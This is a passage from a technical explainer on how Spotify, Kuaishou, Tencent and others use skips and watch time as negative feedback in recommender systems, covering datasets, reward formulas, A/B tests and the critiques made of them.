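On a music service, taking no action looks like approval, because tracks follow one another automatically and the service logs a complete play, whereas a LinkedIn member who takes no action on a post leaves no sign of approval. Skipping a song takes a deliberate press of a button, so it also shows that someone was paying attention. A complete play doesn't show that, since the song may have played to an empty room.

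### Five grades of listening

Much of the public research on skipped songs relies on *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019), a release of 160 million listening sessions from Spotify, where all three researchers worked. Each session has 10 to 20 tracks with no more than a minute between them, and longer sessions are cut off after the twentieth track. The music came from radio, personalised mixes, listeners' own collections and 100 of the most popular playlists.

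For every track, the log records the hour, the type of playlist, whether shuffle was on and whether the listener had a paid account. It also records why the track started and why it ended, such as a press of the forward button. It doesn't identify listeners, so it can't show whether two sessions came from the same person.

The log doesn't give exact playing times either. For privacy and commercial reasons, Spotify sorted them into grades and didn't publish the boundaries. The thesis *The Users' Behaviour in Audio Streaming Services* treats the dataset's four skip flags as five grades. The last column shows which grades counted as a skip in Spotify's 2019 prediction contest.

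| How much of the track played | Flags that are true | A skip in the contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Very, very little | skip 1, skip 2, skip 3 | Yes |
| Very little | skip 2, skip 3 | Yes |
| A little | skip 3 | No |
| Most | none | No |
| All | not skipped | No |

Brost and colleagues describe the third flag differently, as a sign that most of the track played. Under the contest's rule, about 51% of plays counted as skips.

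In one subset of sessions, shuffle chose each next track uniformly at random, which Spotify's ordinary shuffle doesn't do. These sessions come closest to an experiment because neither a recommender nor the listener chose the order.

### The 2019 prediction contest

Entrants saw what a listener did in the first half of a session and had to predict which tracks in the second half the listener would skip. The main score was the mean average accuracy:

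$$\text{MAA}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A(i)\,L(i)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tracks to predict, $L(i)$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and $A(i)$ is the share of the first $i$ predictions that are right. Early mistakes lower the score more than late ones. A model that gets three of four tracks right scores 0.75 if its mistake comes last and 0.48 if it comes first.

The winning entry scored 0.651 and correctly predicted whether the first track was skipped 81.2% of the time. The next two entries scored 0.641 and 0.637. Random guesses for each of ten tracks would score about 0.32 on average, so skips are fairly predictable.

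Meggetto, Revie and colleagues (2023), in *Why People Skip Music?*, seemed to do far better using a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. It scored 0.820, but its inputs included the length of the session and the reason each track ended, which no live system could know in advance. A track that ended because it had finished playing was not skipped. Without these inputs, the score fell to 0.664 and accuracy on the first track fell to 77.3%, which is below the contest winner's.

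Even the score of 0.664 overstates how well the model predicts skips. Its input still included how each track had started, which showed whether the listener had just pressed the forward button on the previous track. The contest hid most such information for the second half of the session. When Meggetto and colleagues also removed the starting reason, the score dropped to 0.389 and first-track accuracy to 47.9%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

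Nothing else mattered nearly as much. Removing information about pauses lowered the model's score by 0.005, and removing every description of the song, including its tempo, key and length, didn't lower it at all. Taste may still matter, but the model couldn't learn that a particular person avoids jazz, because the dataset doesn't identify listeners and the model used only each track's own row of the log.

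The song affects when people skip. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (2019) used more than three billion skips of 100 popular songs to plot how the skip rate changes during each song. The curves were so distinctive that a song's curve from one day could usually be matched to its curves from other days. *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms* (2020) links the timing of skips to events in the music, typically transitions.

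### Skippers and listeners

If the last skip is the best predictor of the next one, skips must come in runs. In 2021, Meggetto and the same colleagues grouped sessions by their pattern of skipping. According to the thesis, they wrote each session as a string of grades from 1 to 5, one per track, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar strings. Statistical checks favoured either two or four groups, and the researchers chose four. "Listeners" play most tracks through and "skippers" abandon most of them. The other two groups switch halfway through the session, one from listening to skipping and the other from skipping to listening.

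The mix depends on the length of the session. These are the weekday figures:

| Tracks in the session | Skippers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.1% | 21.2% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The thesis suggests that people in long sessions have music on in the background, or that the recommender has misjudged what they want. Part of the pattern arises because the dataset measures session length in tracks. In half an hour, a listener can finish seven four-minute songs or skip twenty songs after 90 seconds each.

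Skipping also varies with the time of day and with shuffle or radio listening, though the studies disagree about how. In the thesis, skippers are least common in the morning and most common in the evening. Hypebot's *How long do we listen to a song*, which relays an earlier analysis of Spotify data, reports that people skip more in the morning before work. Shuffle and radio are associated with more skipping in long sessions in the thesis, but with less in the model that Meggetto and colleagues trained.

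A label that ignores all this treats very different events alike. One simple correction would be to subtract the session's average completion from each track's completion. In a session with 18 skips and two complete plays, the average is 0.1, so a skip counts as −0.1 and a complete play as +0.9. In a session with two skips and 18 complete plays, a skip counts as −0.9. This correction can discount skips too much, since someone who skips 18 songs in a row may be getting 18 bad recommendations.

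### Why people skip songs they like

People skip songs for different reasons, and the appropriate response differs for each. Meggetto and colleagues point out that a skip doesn't always mean dislike, since someone may skip a song they love because they heard it on the radio an hour ago. Other people skip a song because it is wrong for the moment, such as a ballad during a run. Some are looking for one particular song and reject everything else, and some skip to steer the recommender.

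| Reason for the skip | What the system should learn |
|---|---|
| Dislike | Stop recommending the song |
| Wrong mood | Avoid similar songs for the rest of the session |
| Heard too often | Rest the song for a few days or weeks |
| Looking for another song | Nothing about this one |

Meggetto and colleagues found in the log that listeners were more likely to skip a track that followed a short pause, and suggest that these listeners may be browsing, trying songs briefly until one fits. Listeners were unlikely to skip after a long pause, perhaps because they had spent the time choosing the song.

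The timing of a skip is a limited guide to whether the listener disliked the song. According to Hypebot, listeners skipped 24.1% of songs within five seconds, 35.1% within thirty seconds and 48.6% before the end, so about half of all skips came in the first five seconds. Five seconds is enough to recognise a familiar song or notice that the mood is wrong, but hardly enough to judge an unfamiliar song. A very early skip may therefore be weaker evidence of dislike than a skip after a minute, although most grading schemes treat it as stronger evidence.

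Complete plays are ambiguous as well. Music Machinery's *The Skip* (2014), the source of Hypebot's figures, found that listeners skipped an average of 14.65 songs per hour, and that they skipped 51.1% of songs on mobile devices and 40.1% on desktop. Netimperative's *Quarter of Spotify tracks skipped in first five seconds* (2014) quotes Paul Lamere, who did the analysis: "when we are more engaged with our music, we skip more". Similarly, Brost and colleagues found that listeners were least likely to skip songs that followed a completed song, and skipped these even less than songs they had picked themselves. They suggest that many of these listeners were in a "lean-back" mode, letting the music run. A system that rewards complete plays may therefore learn to choose music that people don't notice.

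### Completed, skipped and unopened

A model trained only on plays counts a skipped song as a success and a song the listener never started as a failure, even though the skip is stronger evidence of dislike. In *Leveraging post-click feedback for content recommendations* (2019), Wen, Yang and Estrin distinguished between items that were completed, skipped and never started. They applied this distinction to Spotify sessions and to short videos from ByteDance, adapting both of the standard methods described earlier, weighted matrix factorisation and BPR.

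The effect of the weights is easiest to see in a simplified squared-error loss for one song, to which the model gives a single score $\hat{y}$:

$$a\,C\,(1-\hat{y})^2+b\,S\,\hat{y}^2+c\,U\,\hat{y}^2$$

$C$, $S$ and $U$ are the numbers of sessions in which people completed the song, skipped it or never opened it, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights. The score that minimises the loss is

$$\hat{y}=\frac{aC}{aC+bS+cU}$$

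Suppose two invented songs are each offered in 1,000 sessions. Listeners finish the first song in 30 sessions, skip it in 70 and leave it unopened in 900. They finish the second in 25, skip it in 15 and leave it unopened in 960. Each song's score is the share of its total weight that comes from completed plays. If a completed play has a weight of 1, and a skip and an unopened song each have a weight of 0.01, the first song scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72. If the weight on skips rises to 1, the second scores higher, 0.50 to 0.28. The order changes once a skip counts about five times as much as an unopened song.

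The code that Wen and colleagues published weights positive and negative examples separately, at 0.6 and 0.2 in its Spotify example. No single setting is right for every service, because the meaning of "unopened" varies. A person scrolling through short videos might see a cover picture and decline the video, but a listener has made no decision about a song that never came up on a shuffled playlist.

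The researchers also changed the test, because the ordinary test would give a model credit for predicting the first song's 70 skips. Their test counts completed items as successes and skipped items as failures. It treats unopened items as missing data, so a model isn't penalized for recommending something the listener never came across.

In their work on misleading news clicks, Wang and colleagues object that these methods need extra feedback, which is often scarce. This objection is weaker for music streaming, where a service can record how every play ended.

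### Skips as contrasts

Two studies used skips as negative signals in sequential recommendation, which chooses the next song based on the ones before it. *Leveraging Negative Signals with Self-Attention for Sequential Music Recommendation* (2023) counted only the two briefest grades of skip in the Spotify data, to make sure that each skip showed strong rejection. *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning* (2024) used skips in contrastive learning, which trains a model to place matching items close together and others far apart.

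In a common form of contrastive loss, with skipped songs as the negatives, the model minimises

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity between the session so far and a song the listener went on to play, each $s_j$ is the session's similarity to a skipped song, and $\tau$ is a constant. As with LinkedIn's ignored posts, training pushes hardest on the negatives that look most suitable. This is useful if the listener disliked those songs. If the listener was only tired of a favourite, the largest correction falls on the song that suits them best.

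The amount of negative evidence depends heavily on the data. The 2024 study drew about nine million plays from the Spotify dataset, and roughly half were skips. In the 2023 study's sample, only about 15% were skips. That sample averaged fewer than five plays per session, although every session in the full dataset has at least ten, so preparing the sample must have removed many plays, perhaps including skips.

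The 2024 study also used listening histories from Last.fm, a music-tracking site. These have no skip flags, so the researchers counted a skip whenever the next track started within 30 seconds. Only 0.8% of plays in the data from 2005 to 2009 counted as skips under this rule, too few to learn from. The researchers point out that streaming was not yet the main way to listen. They then chose sessions so that about half contained a skip, which raised the rate to 11%. A model trained on that sample therefore learns from data with a much higher skip rate than the listeners' actual one.

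### Rewarding a whole session

All these methods assess a song by what happened while it was playing. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, July 2026) describes a recommender that also uses what the listener did next. The researchers, most of them at the Russian internet company VK, trained and tested it on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions, but it has not run on a live service.

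The reward for each recommended track is

$$r_t=\text{like}_t+\tfrac{1}{10}\,\text{share played}_t$$

where the first term is 1 if the person liked the track and 0 otherwise. A complete play without a like earns 0.1, and a track abandoned after 5% earns 0.005. A skip never earns less than zero. Likes are rare, at 1.13% of tracks, but each is worth as much as ten complete plays.

Training makes each past recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward from that track to the end of the session, with later tracks discounted by 10% per step:

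$$R_t=r_t+0.9\,r_{t+1}+0.9^2\,r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

It also adjusts for the fact that a different recommender chose the songs in the data. Because no reward is negative, training never directly lowers a skipped song. The song loses rank only because training raises other songs more, much as an ignored post on X can lose rank without a penalty.

A skipped song can even get a high score. Suppose a listener abandons one song after 5%, then plays the next in full, likes it and ends the session. The skipped song gets a total of 0.995. If a listener instead plays a song in full, then abandons the next after 5% and ends the session, the completed song gets only 0.1045. Over many sessions, these chance effects should average out, and a frequently skipped song will keep a high score only if good listening tends to follow it. A skip that ends the session leaves a song with a low score because no later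 listening adds to its total.

Matveev and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones. One learned to predict the next recommended track, whatever the listener did with it. The other learned only from tracks that people had liked or played in full, which excluded songs abandoned in their last few seconds as well as those abandoned at once. The table gives two estimates of the discounted reward per session. The first relies entirely on a model that predicts listeners' reactions, while the second also uses the rewards in the logs.

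| Training method | Prediction model only | Predictions and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Next track | 0.528 | 0.605 |
| Liked or completed tracks only | 0.538 | 0.618 |
| Whole-session reward | 0.540 | 0.631 |

The whole-session model scored highest on both estimates, but it beat the second method by only 0.2% on one and 2.0% on the other. Leaving out skipped and unfinished songs accounted for more than half of the total gain on either measure. The logged sessions averaged 0.586, which is above every figure in the first column and below every figure in the second, so only the second estimate suggests that the three methods would beat the recommender that produced the data.

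Matveev and colleagues also had each model simulate several eight-song continuations and play the first song of the best one. Predicted rewards rose for all three models. As the researchers acknowledge, this isn't independent evidence of better recommendations, because the same prediction model chose the songs and scored the results. They next plan to check how well their offline measures agree with A/B tests on a short-video platform.

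## Kuaishou in 2023: a three-second rule for short videos

Short-video apps such as TikTok and Kuaishou, one of the largest in China, play each video as soon as it appears. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Video-length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation*, point out that people no longer choose a video from a set, but watch the one in front of them or skip to the next. The app has no clicks to learn from, so it relies mainly on viewing time, which tends to be higher for long videos.

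Few viewers like, dislike or comment on a video, so a skip is often the only response the app gets. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou used skips in its ranking.

### Three labels

Kuaishou labels each view by how long it lasted:

| Label | Condition | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
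| Glance | Under three seconds | Negative |
| Engaged view | Longer than 50% of the video's other viewers | Positive |
| Focused view | Longer than 60% of the video's other viewers | Stronger positive |

A new video has no other viewers to compare with, so Kuaishou applies the two percentages to the video's length instead.

A view can get several labels or none. If a typical viewer stays with a video for 12 seconds, an eight-second view gets no label. If 70% of viewers leave a video within three seconds, a view that ends within that time but lasts longer than 65% of the others gets all three labels.

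Comparing people who watched the same video removes much of the advantage of long videos. But it has the same drawback as LinkedIn's long-dwell label, because about half the views of every video count as engaged, however bad the video is. The positive labels show which viewers a video suits best, but only the glance label can show that one established video keeps people watching better than another.

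### From the label to the ranking

The model first uses the labels in the user's history, where it represents each past video as a list of numbers and adds a 1 or 0 for each of the three labels. A video the user left after two seconds therefore stays in the history, usually marked 0, 0, 1. A self-attention network then weighs each entry against the others and turns the sequence into a summary of the user's tastes.

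The model combines this summary with facts about the user, the candidate video and the page, and predicts the chance of each label. The three predictions share a set of $N$ small networks, $f_1$ to $f_N$, but each prediction mixes their outputs in its own proportions:

$$o_k=\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i^k f_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the combined input and $g_i^k$ is the share of network $i$ in the prediction of label $k$. A final step turns $o_k$ into a probability. The ranking score is the usual weighted sum of the predictions, with a negative weight for the glance. The paper doesn't give the weights.

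Because of how the model is trained, its glance prediction may not measure how likely a user is to skip a video they are shown. For each label, the model learns from videos that got the label and from random videos for which the user has no recorded response. Suppose someone skips 80 of the 400 cooking videos Kuaishou shows them and 12 of the 20 golf videos. Golf has three times the skip rate. But if the catalogue has as many golf videos as cooking videos, a model that compares skips with random videos will rate cooking as more likely to be skipped, because most of this person's skips were cooking videos. The same effect inflates the positive predictions for cooking, so whether cooking gains or loses overall depends on the weights. Comparing skipped videos with videos the user saw and kept watching would avoid the problem.

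### The seven-day test

Pan and colleagues tested the system for seven days on 5% of Kuaishou's users, split into two equal groups. The true sample size is unclear, because they report hundreds of millions of people in the sample but also say that Kuaishou has tens of billions of users, which is more than the world's population.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Active users | +0.055% |
| Time spent in the app | +0.150% |
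| Likes | +0.042% |
| People using "reduce similar videos" | −0.049% |
| Uses of "reduce similar videos" | −0.251% |
| Ratio of positive to negative questionnaire answers | +1.060% |
| Dislikes in the questionnaire | −1.552% |

Uses of "reduce similar videos" fell by about one in 400. Nearly as many people pressed the button as before, but they pressed it less often. This drop is better evidence of satisfaction than the extra viewing time, because pressing the button is explicit negative feedback and the model was not trained to predict it.

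Users gave their opinions directly through a questionnaire that popped up in the app, but the paper doesn't report how many people answered. Its text reports a 0.089% fall in negative answers, but its table gives the same figure as a rise in the ratio of positive to negative feedback on videos. If the two questionnaire figures above count the same answers, positive answers also fell, by about 0.5%, so the drop in dislikes may partly reflect fewer replies.

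Kuaishou ran the test on two pages. The Featured page plays one video at a time, and the Discover page shows videos in a traditional two-column grid. Uses of "reduce similar videos" fell by 0.093% on Featured and by 2.182% on Discover. The benefit was much larger on Discover, although skips matter most on Featured. Perhaps leaving within three seconds is a clearer rejection when the viewer chose the video from a grid.

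Unlike Pinterest's first penalty, Kuaishou's system didn't seem to harm less active users. Recently registered users spent 0.029% less time in the app on the first day but 0.282% more on the last.

The test can't show how much of this came from skips. Pan and colleagues made the baseline by removing the mixed-feedback encoder, the part that reads the history with all three labels, so the new system gained a record of engaged and focused views as well as glances, plus the network that reads them. If the baseline kept the rest of the model, as the description implies, both groups also had the penalty for predicted glances, and the test doesn't measure the penalty's effect. A cleaner test would have given both groups the encoder and hidden only the glance labels from one.

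### Skipped videos that resemble watched ones

A companion study, *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023), examined the skips themselves. In the study, "passive-negative feedback" means skipping a video within three seconds, as opposed to pressing a button such as "not interested". On Kuaishou, such skips were almost as common as views of adequate length, while button presses were extremely rare.

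The researchers first took SASRec, a standard model that predicts the next item from a sequence, and added skipped videos to the random ones it used as negatives. This lowered the share of cases in which the model ranked a positive video above a negative one, from 58.3% to 55.1% on Kuaishou data and from 64.5% to 56.8% on data from WeChat's video service.

The videos' categories, which Kuaishou arranges in three levels from broad to narrow, suggest why. Skipped videos were more likely than random videos to share a category with videos the user had watched at around the same time, and the difference was clearest at the narrower levels. A model that treats each skip as a rejection therefore gives a lower rank to videos similar to the ones the user enjoys.

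Pan and colleagues infer that the recommender chose the right subject but got something else wrong, such as the style, the creator or the music. The category data alone can't establish this. A recommender mostly shows people subjects they like, so the videos they skip will resemble the ones they watch. Someone may also have skipped a video because they had seen enough of the subject that day.

Their model, SINE, looks for the aspect that separates a watched video from a recently skipped one. It learns several "sub-interests", each a list of numbers $z_k$, and assigns each watched video to the one with the largest difference:

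$$\hat z=\arg\max_k\,(e_+\cdot z_k-e_-\cdot z_k)$$

where $e_+$ represents the watched video and $e_-$ the skipped one. Suppose someone watches a cat video with calm music just after skipping a cat video with loud music. The watched video might match a "cats" sub-interest at 0.9 and a "calm music" one at 0.7, while the skipped video matches them at 0.8 and 0.1. The differences are 0.1 and 0.6, so the model attributes the view to the music. The real sub-interests have no such names, because the model learns them from data.

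SINE ranked positive videos above negative ones 63.6% of the time on Kuaishou and 66.1% on WeChat, while the best competing models scored 61.1% and 65.0%. Without negative feedback, SINE's scores fell to 57.2% and 60.8%, but that version also lost the sub-interests, which depend on skips, so the comparison removed two things at once, as the live test did.

The test was also easier than real use because it counted only views longer than half the video, as positives, and views shorter than three seconds, as negatives. It left out everything in between.

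### Immediate and delayed skips

Some earlier methods counted every unfinished video as a negative. In *Exploiting Fine-Grained Skip Behaviors for Micro-Video Recommendation* (2025), Lee, Park and Lee argued that someone who leaves after 20 seconds may have liked what they saw. They found that most skips in two public datasets came in the first five seconds, although the videos' lengths were spread fairly evenly. They therefore divided views into three groups: complete plays, skips after at least five seconds ("less positive") and skips before five seconds (negative).

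Complete plays and delayed skips each form a network of links between users and videos. The model learns from each network separately, then averages the results. Immediate skips are used only in training, which uses the BPR loss described earlier to make the model score complete plays above both delayed and immediate skips. The method beat three earlier ones on all eight accuracy measures in both datasets.

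However, the training never directly requires a delayed skip to score above an immediate one. Another term in the loss even labels both 0, which is the error the method was meant to correct. The model still distinguishes the two mainly because only delayed skips help to describe the user's interests.

### Asking a language model why

Viewing time can't show whether a user swiped by accident. In two papers at the AAAI conference in 2026, overlapping teams that include Tencent staff used language models to infer why a user skipped a video. Both papers defined a skip as watching less than 30% of a video, so watching 17 seconds of a one-minute video could count as a "fast skip".

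In *G-UBS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues tried to correct for noise in one person's behaviour by looking at similar people. A language model sorts users into groups, such as followers of health news, and writes a profile of each group. A second model then learns from the individual, a similar user and the group profile. It predicts whether the person will skip a video and chooses one of three causes for the skip: the content (such as clickbait or gore), the recommender (such as repetition) or the user (such as a slip of the thumb).

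The model's choice of cause matched the label 62.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the next best model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels and people checked them, but nobody asked the users. The model predicted skips with 72.9% accuracy. About 77% of views in the viewing records were not skips, so always answering "no skip" would do better on a test with the same mix.

One of the paper's examples shows how group profiles can mislead. A 54-year-old man listed extreme sports among his interests, and the candidate video showed a jump from the Burj Khalifa. The model predicted a skip because people his age might find the height unpleasant. The prediction may have been right for this man, but a system that works this way can withhold a video because of someone's age even when it matches an interest they listed.

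*When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, addresses the related error of suppressing a whole subject because a user disliked one video. In their example, a woman who likes videos of food, animals and babies objects to one of people barbecuing rabbits. Showing her fewer food videos would not address her objection. Their system uses one model to build a psychological profile from her viewing, another to analyse the video's images and title, and a third to predict whether she will reject it and why.

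On Tencent News, the researchers used the system to remove videos that users seemed likely to reject. Fast skips fell from 23.7% to 14.3% of views, and dislikes fell from 0.61% to 0.35%. The comparison covered "selected users" over a few days, and the paper doesn't report how many users there were or whether the researchers assigned them at random.

The filter achieved this despite poor predictions. In offline tests, it predicted skips with an accuracy of 61.2%, and people had skipped only 40.4% of the videos it flagged. It caught 78.2% of skips, but these figures together imply that it also flagged about 45% of the videos people had not skipped. A service with thousands of candidates can discard that many good videos without viewers missing them, but the creators of those videos lose views.

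### Keeping only the skips that make sense

By July 2026, Kuaishou had a stricter standard for a successful view. *RECAP* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) reports that Kuaishou's production system counts a view as an "effective view" if someone watches for more than seven seconds or to the end. In the paper's data, every other view in the single-column feed is negative, so a five-second view that would not have been labelled a glance in 2023 can now be labelled negative.

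Zhao and colleagues worried that many of these labels reflect habit or circumstance. They gave a language model a user's recently watched videos, plus one video the user then watched and one they skipped, and asked which of the two the user was more likely to have watched. They repeated this with different pairs to measure how often the model's answers agreed with each label. The system dropped labels with low agreement, about 35% of the total.

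The remaining labels helped train another language model, which writes and updates a short description of each user's interests. Training on the filtered labels instead of all of them raised accuracy from 75.4% to 75.7% on filtered test data, and from 58.7% to 58.8% on unfiltered data. In a seven-day A/B test on Kuaishou's overseas service, the full system raised time spent per user by 0.139%. The control group had no written descriptions, so that figure doesn't measure the filter's effect alone.

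The filter also tends to remove evidence that a user's interests are changing. If someone who has only watched football videos watches one about woodworking, the language model will probably predict a skip, and the system may discard the view as unreliable when it could equally be the first sign of a new interest.

### Skips as items in the history

Many recommenders build a user's history only from items the user liked. Cheng, Liu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Positive Signals* (Tencent, June 2026) that this leaves out most of what users do. Their method fills half of a fixed-length history with the most recent positive items and half with the most recent negative ones, labels each as positive or negative, and sorts them by time. It then adjusts each past item according to the candidate, so that a skipped cooking video can count for more when the candidate is also about cooking.

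Across five models and three datasets, the method raised the standard accuracy measure by 1.9% to 9.6%. Most of the gain came from adding the marked negatives, and the second step added a little more. Processing positive and negative items in separate networks, which loses their relative order, gave worse results, perhaps because a skip means something different just before a related video that the user watches.

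LinkedIn's retrieval model, by contrast, did better without ignored posts, but when it included them, it averaged them together with the posts members had engaged with. The usefulness of skips in a user's history seems to depend on whether the model can clearly distinguish them from positive interactions.

When Cheng and colleagues assigned the marks at random, accuracy fell well below that of a history with only positive items. On KuaiRec, a public set of Kuaishou viewing records, they counted a view as positive only if it lasted at least twice the length of the video, so even watching a video once from start to finish counted as negative. Under this rule, 92.6% of views were negative. The gains of 4.2% to 5.5% on KuaiRec therefore show that a fuller record of viewing helps, but not that skips in the usual sense do.

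These studies disagree about which views are negative, as two examples show:

| Rule | 4 seconds of a 12-second video | 10 seconds of a 60-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues (Kuaishou, 2023) | Not a glance | Not a glance |
| Lee and colleagues | Negative | Less positive |
| Chen and colleagues (Tencent News) | Not a fast skip | Fast skip |
| Zhao and colleagues (Kuaishou, 2026) | Negative | Effective view |
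| Cheng and colleagues (KuaiRec) | Negative | Negative |

### Winning the first three seconds

A three-second rule is appealing because viewers make many of their decisions in the opening seconds, and because a video of any length can be labeled after three seconds. But the rule gives the opening far more influence on the ranking than the rest of the video.

Suppose two one-minute videos have these invented audiences:

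| | Slow start | Strong hook |
|---|---|---|
| Leave within 3 seconds | 40% | 10% |
| Leave between 3 and 30 seconds | 10% | 70% |
| Stay longer than 30 seconds | 50% | 20% |

The second video might open with a hook that promises something the rest of the video doesn't deliver. Kuaishou's positive labels are about the same on average for both videos, because each label compares a video's viewers only with one another. About 50% of each video's views count as engaged and 40% as focused. If the model predicts these rates correctly and the weights are 1, 1 and −1, the slow starter scores 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.5, and the video with the hook scores 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.8. The video with the hook therefore scores higher, although far more people stay with the slow starter.

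The model's predictions can still favour a slow-starting video for a viewer who tends to watch similar videos longer than others do. But other things being equal, a policy that learns from the glance label will show more videos that keep viewers from skipping in the first three seconds, which gives creators a reason to make them. Lee and colleagues note that people in the video business already stress the importance of the opening.

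Kuaishou's later seven-second standard counts a view as negative when a video's opening holds the viewer for only five seconds, but it does the same to more short views that people enjoyed. Very short clips also succeed more easily under it, since a five-second clip counts as watched to the end after only five seconds.

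## Kuaishou's OneRec-V2: rewarding long plays and ignoring short ones

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, August 2025) describes a Kuaishou recommender that doesn't penalise short views. It rewards plays that are long for that viewer, penalises explicit dislikes, and gives everything else a reward of zero.

OneRec-V2 is a generative recommender. It generates a code for the next video, much as a language model generates the next word, whereas most systems score a list of candidates one by one. Each code has three parts, and the model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to every option for each part. The model first learns to predict the next video in people's histories, and reinforcement learning then raises or lowers these probabilities according to the reward.

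### Why seconds are a poor measure of interest

Duration bias is the distortion that arises because watch time depends on a video's length as well as on the viewer's interest. If someone watches a ten-second clip to the end and then leaves a four-minute video after 20 seconds, the longer video has twice the watch time, even though the viewer left with more than 90% of it still to go. Using the share watched instead tends to favour short videos, since two minutes of the longer one would count for less than six seconds of the clip.

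A recommender can make duration bias worse. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) found that Kuaishou's impressions shifted towards longer videos over 11 months as the platform tried to increase watch time. Those extra impressions became training data, which gave long videos more influence over the next model.

To correct this, they sorted videos by length into 30 groups of equal size and replaced each watch time with its percentile within the group. A model predicted the percentile, and the system converted it back into seconds. In a one-day A/B test, this raised watch time by 0.746% compared with predicting seconds directly, while likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

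The method predicts watch time better, but Kuaishou still ranked videos by the converted seconds, so long videos kept their advantage. If the 70th percentile is nine seconds for short clips and 50 seconds for long videos, a long video at that percentile ranks above a short clip at the same percentile. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they regarded longer viewing of longer videos as natural and wanted only to stop length from distorting what the model learned.

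Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, raised a different objection. Two people may both finish a 30-second video, one having seen enough and the other wanting more, but grouping by length gives both plays the same top mark. The researchers tried to estimate $w^c$, the time a person would have watched if the video had been long enough. For a video of length $d$, the log shows only

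$$w=\min(w^c,\,d)$$

If someone leaves early, the model learns from the observed viewing time, but if they finish, it learns only that $w^c$ was at least $d$. In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, people who finished long videos liked or forwarded them more often than people who finished short ones, which fits the idea that finishing a short video shows less interest.

Watch time is similarly cut off at zero, so an instant skip looks the same whether the viewer was mildly bored or disgusted. Zhao and colleagues mention this in a footnote but set it aside because they were more interested in the videos people like. OneRec-V2 has much the same emphasis.

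### From a play to a reward

OneRec-V2 compares each play with the same person's past plays of videos of similar length. It first puts a video of $d$ seconds into a bucket:

$$b=\lfloor\log_\beta(d+\epsilon)\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents problems with very short videos. The OneRec team doesn't give a value for the base $\beta$. If it were 2, one bucket would run from 32 to 64 seconds and the next from 64 to 128. These widening buckets suit a catalogue with many short videos and few long ones.

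The system then calculates $q$, the share of the person's past plays in that bucket that were no longer than the new one. It sorts the plays in a training batch by $q$ and sets a cut-off $\tau$ that separates the top quarter. The reward is

$$A=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } q>\tau \text{ and the viewer gave no explicit negative feedback}\\-1 & \text{if the viewer gave explicit negative feedback}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

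Take a 60-second video and a viewer whose eight past plays in the bucket lasted 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 30 and 45 seconds. With a cut-off of 0.75, the rewards are:

| What the viewer does | Percentile $q$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves after 2 seconds | 0.125 | 0 |
| Leaves after 12 seconds | 0.625 | 0 |
| Leaves after 20 seconds | 0.750 | 0 |
| Leaves after 30 seconds | 0.875 | +1 |
| Watches for 30 seconds, then presses "dislike" | 0.875 | −1 |

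An instant skip and a 12-second play both score zero, though Kuaishou's three-second label would have separated them. An opening that holds this viewer for five seconds is not rewarded by itself, because they have to watch for 30 seconds.

The rule compares each play with the user's own past plays, which helps with people who skip a lot. But if all of someone's past plays in a bucket lasted one or two seconds, a video can get the full reward for a play of two and a half seconds. Like LinkedIn's long-dwell label, the rule also labels a fixed share of plays as positive, here about a quarter, however bad the recommendations are.

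Some duration bias remains within each bucket. With a base of 2, a viewer who finishes nearly every video might have past plays of 35, 40, 42, 45, 50, 54, 58 and 62 seconds in one bucket. If they watch a 33-second video to the end, the play ranks at 0 and gets no reward, even if they loved it. If they leave a 63-second video three seconds early, the play ranks at 0.875 and gets a reward of +1. Narrower buckets would reduce this bias but leave fewer past plays to compare with. Zhan and colleagues faced the same trade-off. Their predictions improved with more groups up to about 30, then got worse.

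### Why zero is not neutral

The model's probabilities must add up to one, so raising some of them lowers the others. If $z_i$ is the model's raw output for video $i$, the probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A reward of +1 for video $a$ raises $z_a$ in proportion to $1-p_a$ and lowers every other $z_j$ in proportion to $p_j$. The table shows one such step in an invented catalogue of three videos, with a deliberately large step size of 1.

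| Video | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched for a long time | +1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Skipped after two seconds | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Never shown | none | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The skipped video loses more than a third of its probability without a penalty, and the video the viewer never had a chance to watch loses nearly a third.

On average, a zero can even work exactly like a negative reward. Suppose the training videos are drawn according to the model's own probabilities. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward then adds this to the average update:

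$$\sum_i p_i\,c\,\nabla\ln p_i=c\,\nabla\sum_i p_i=0$$

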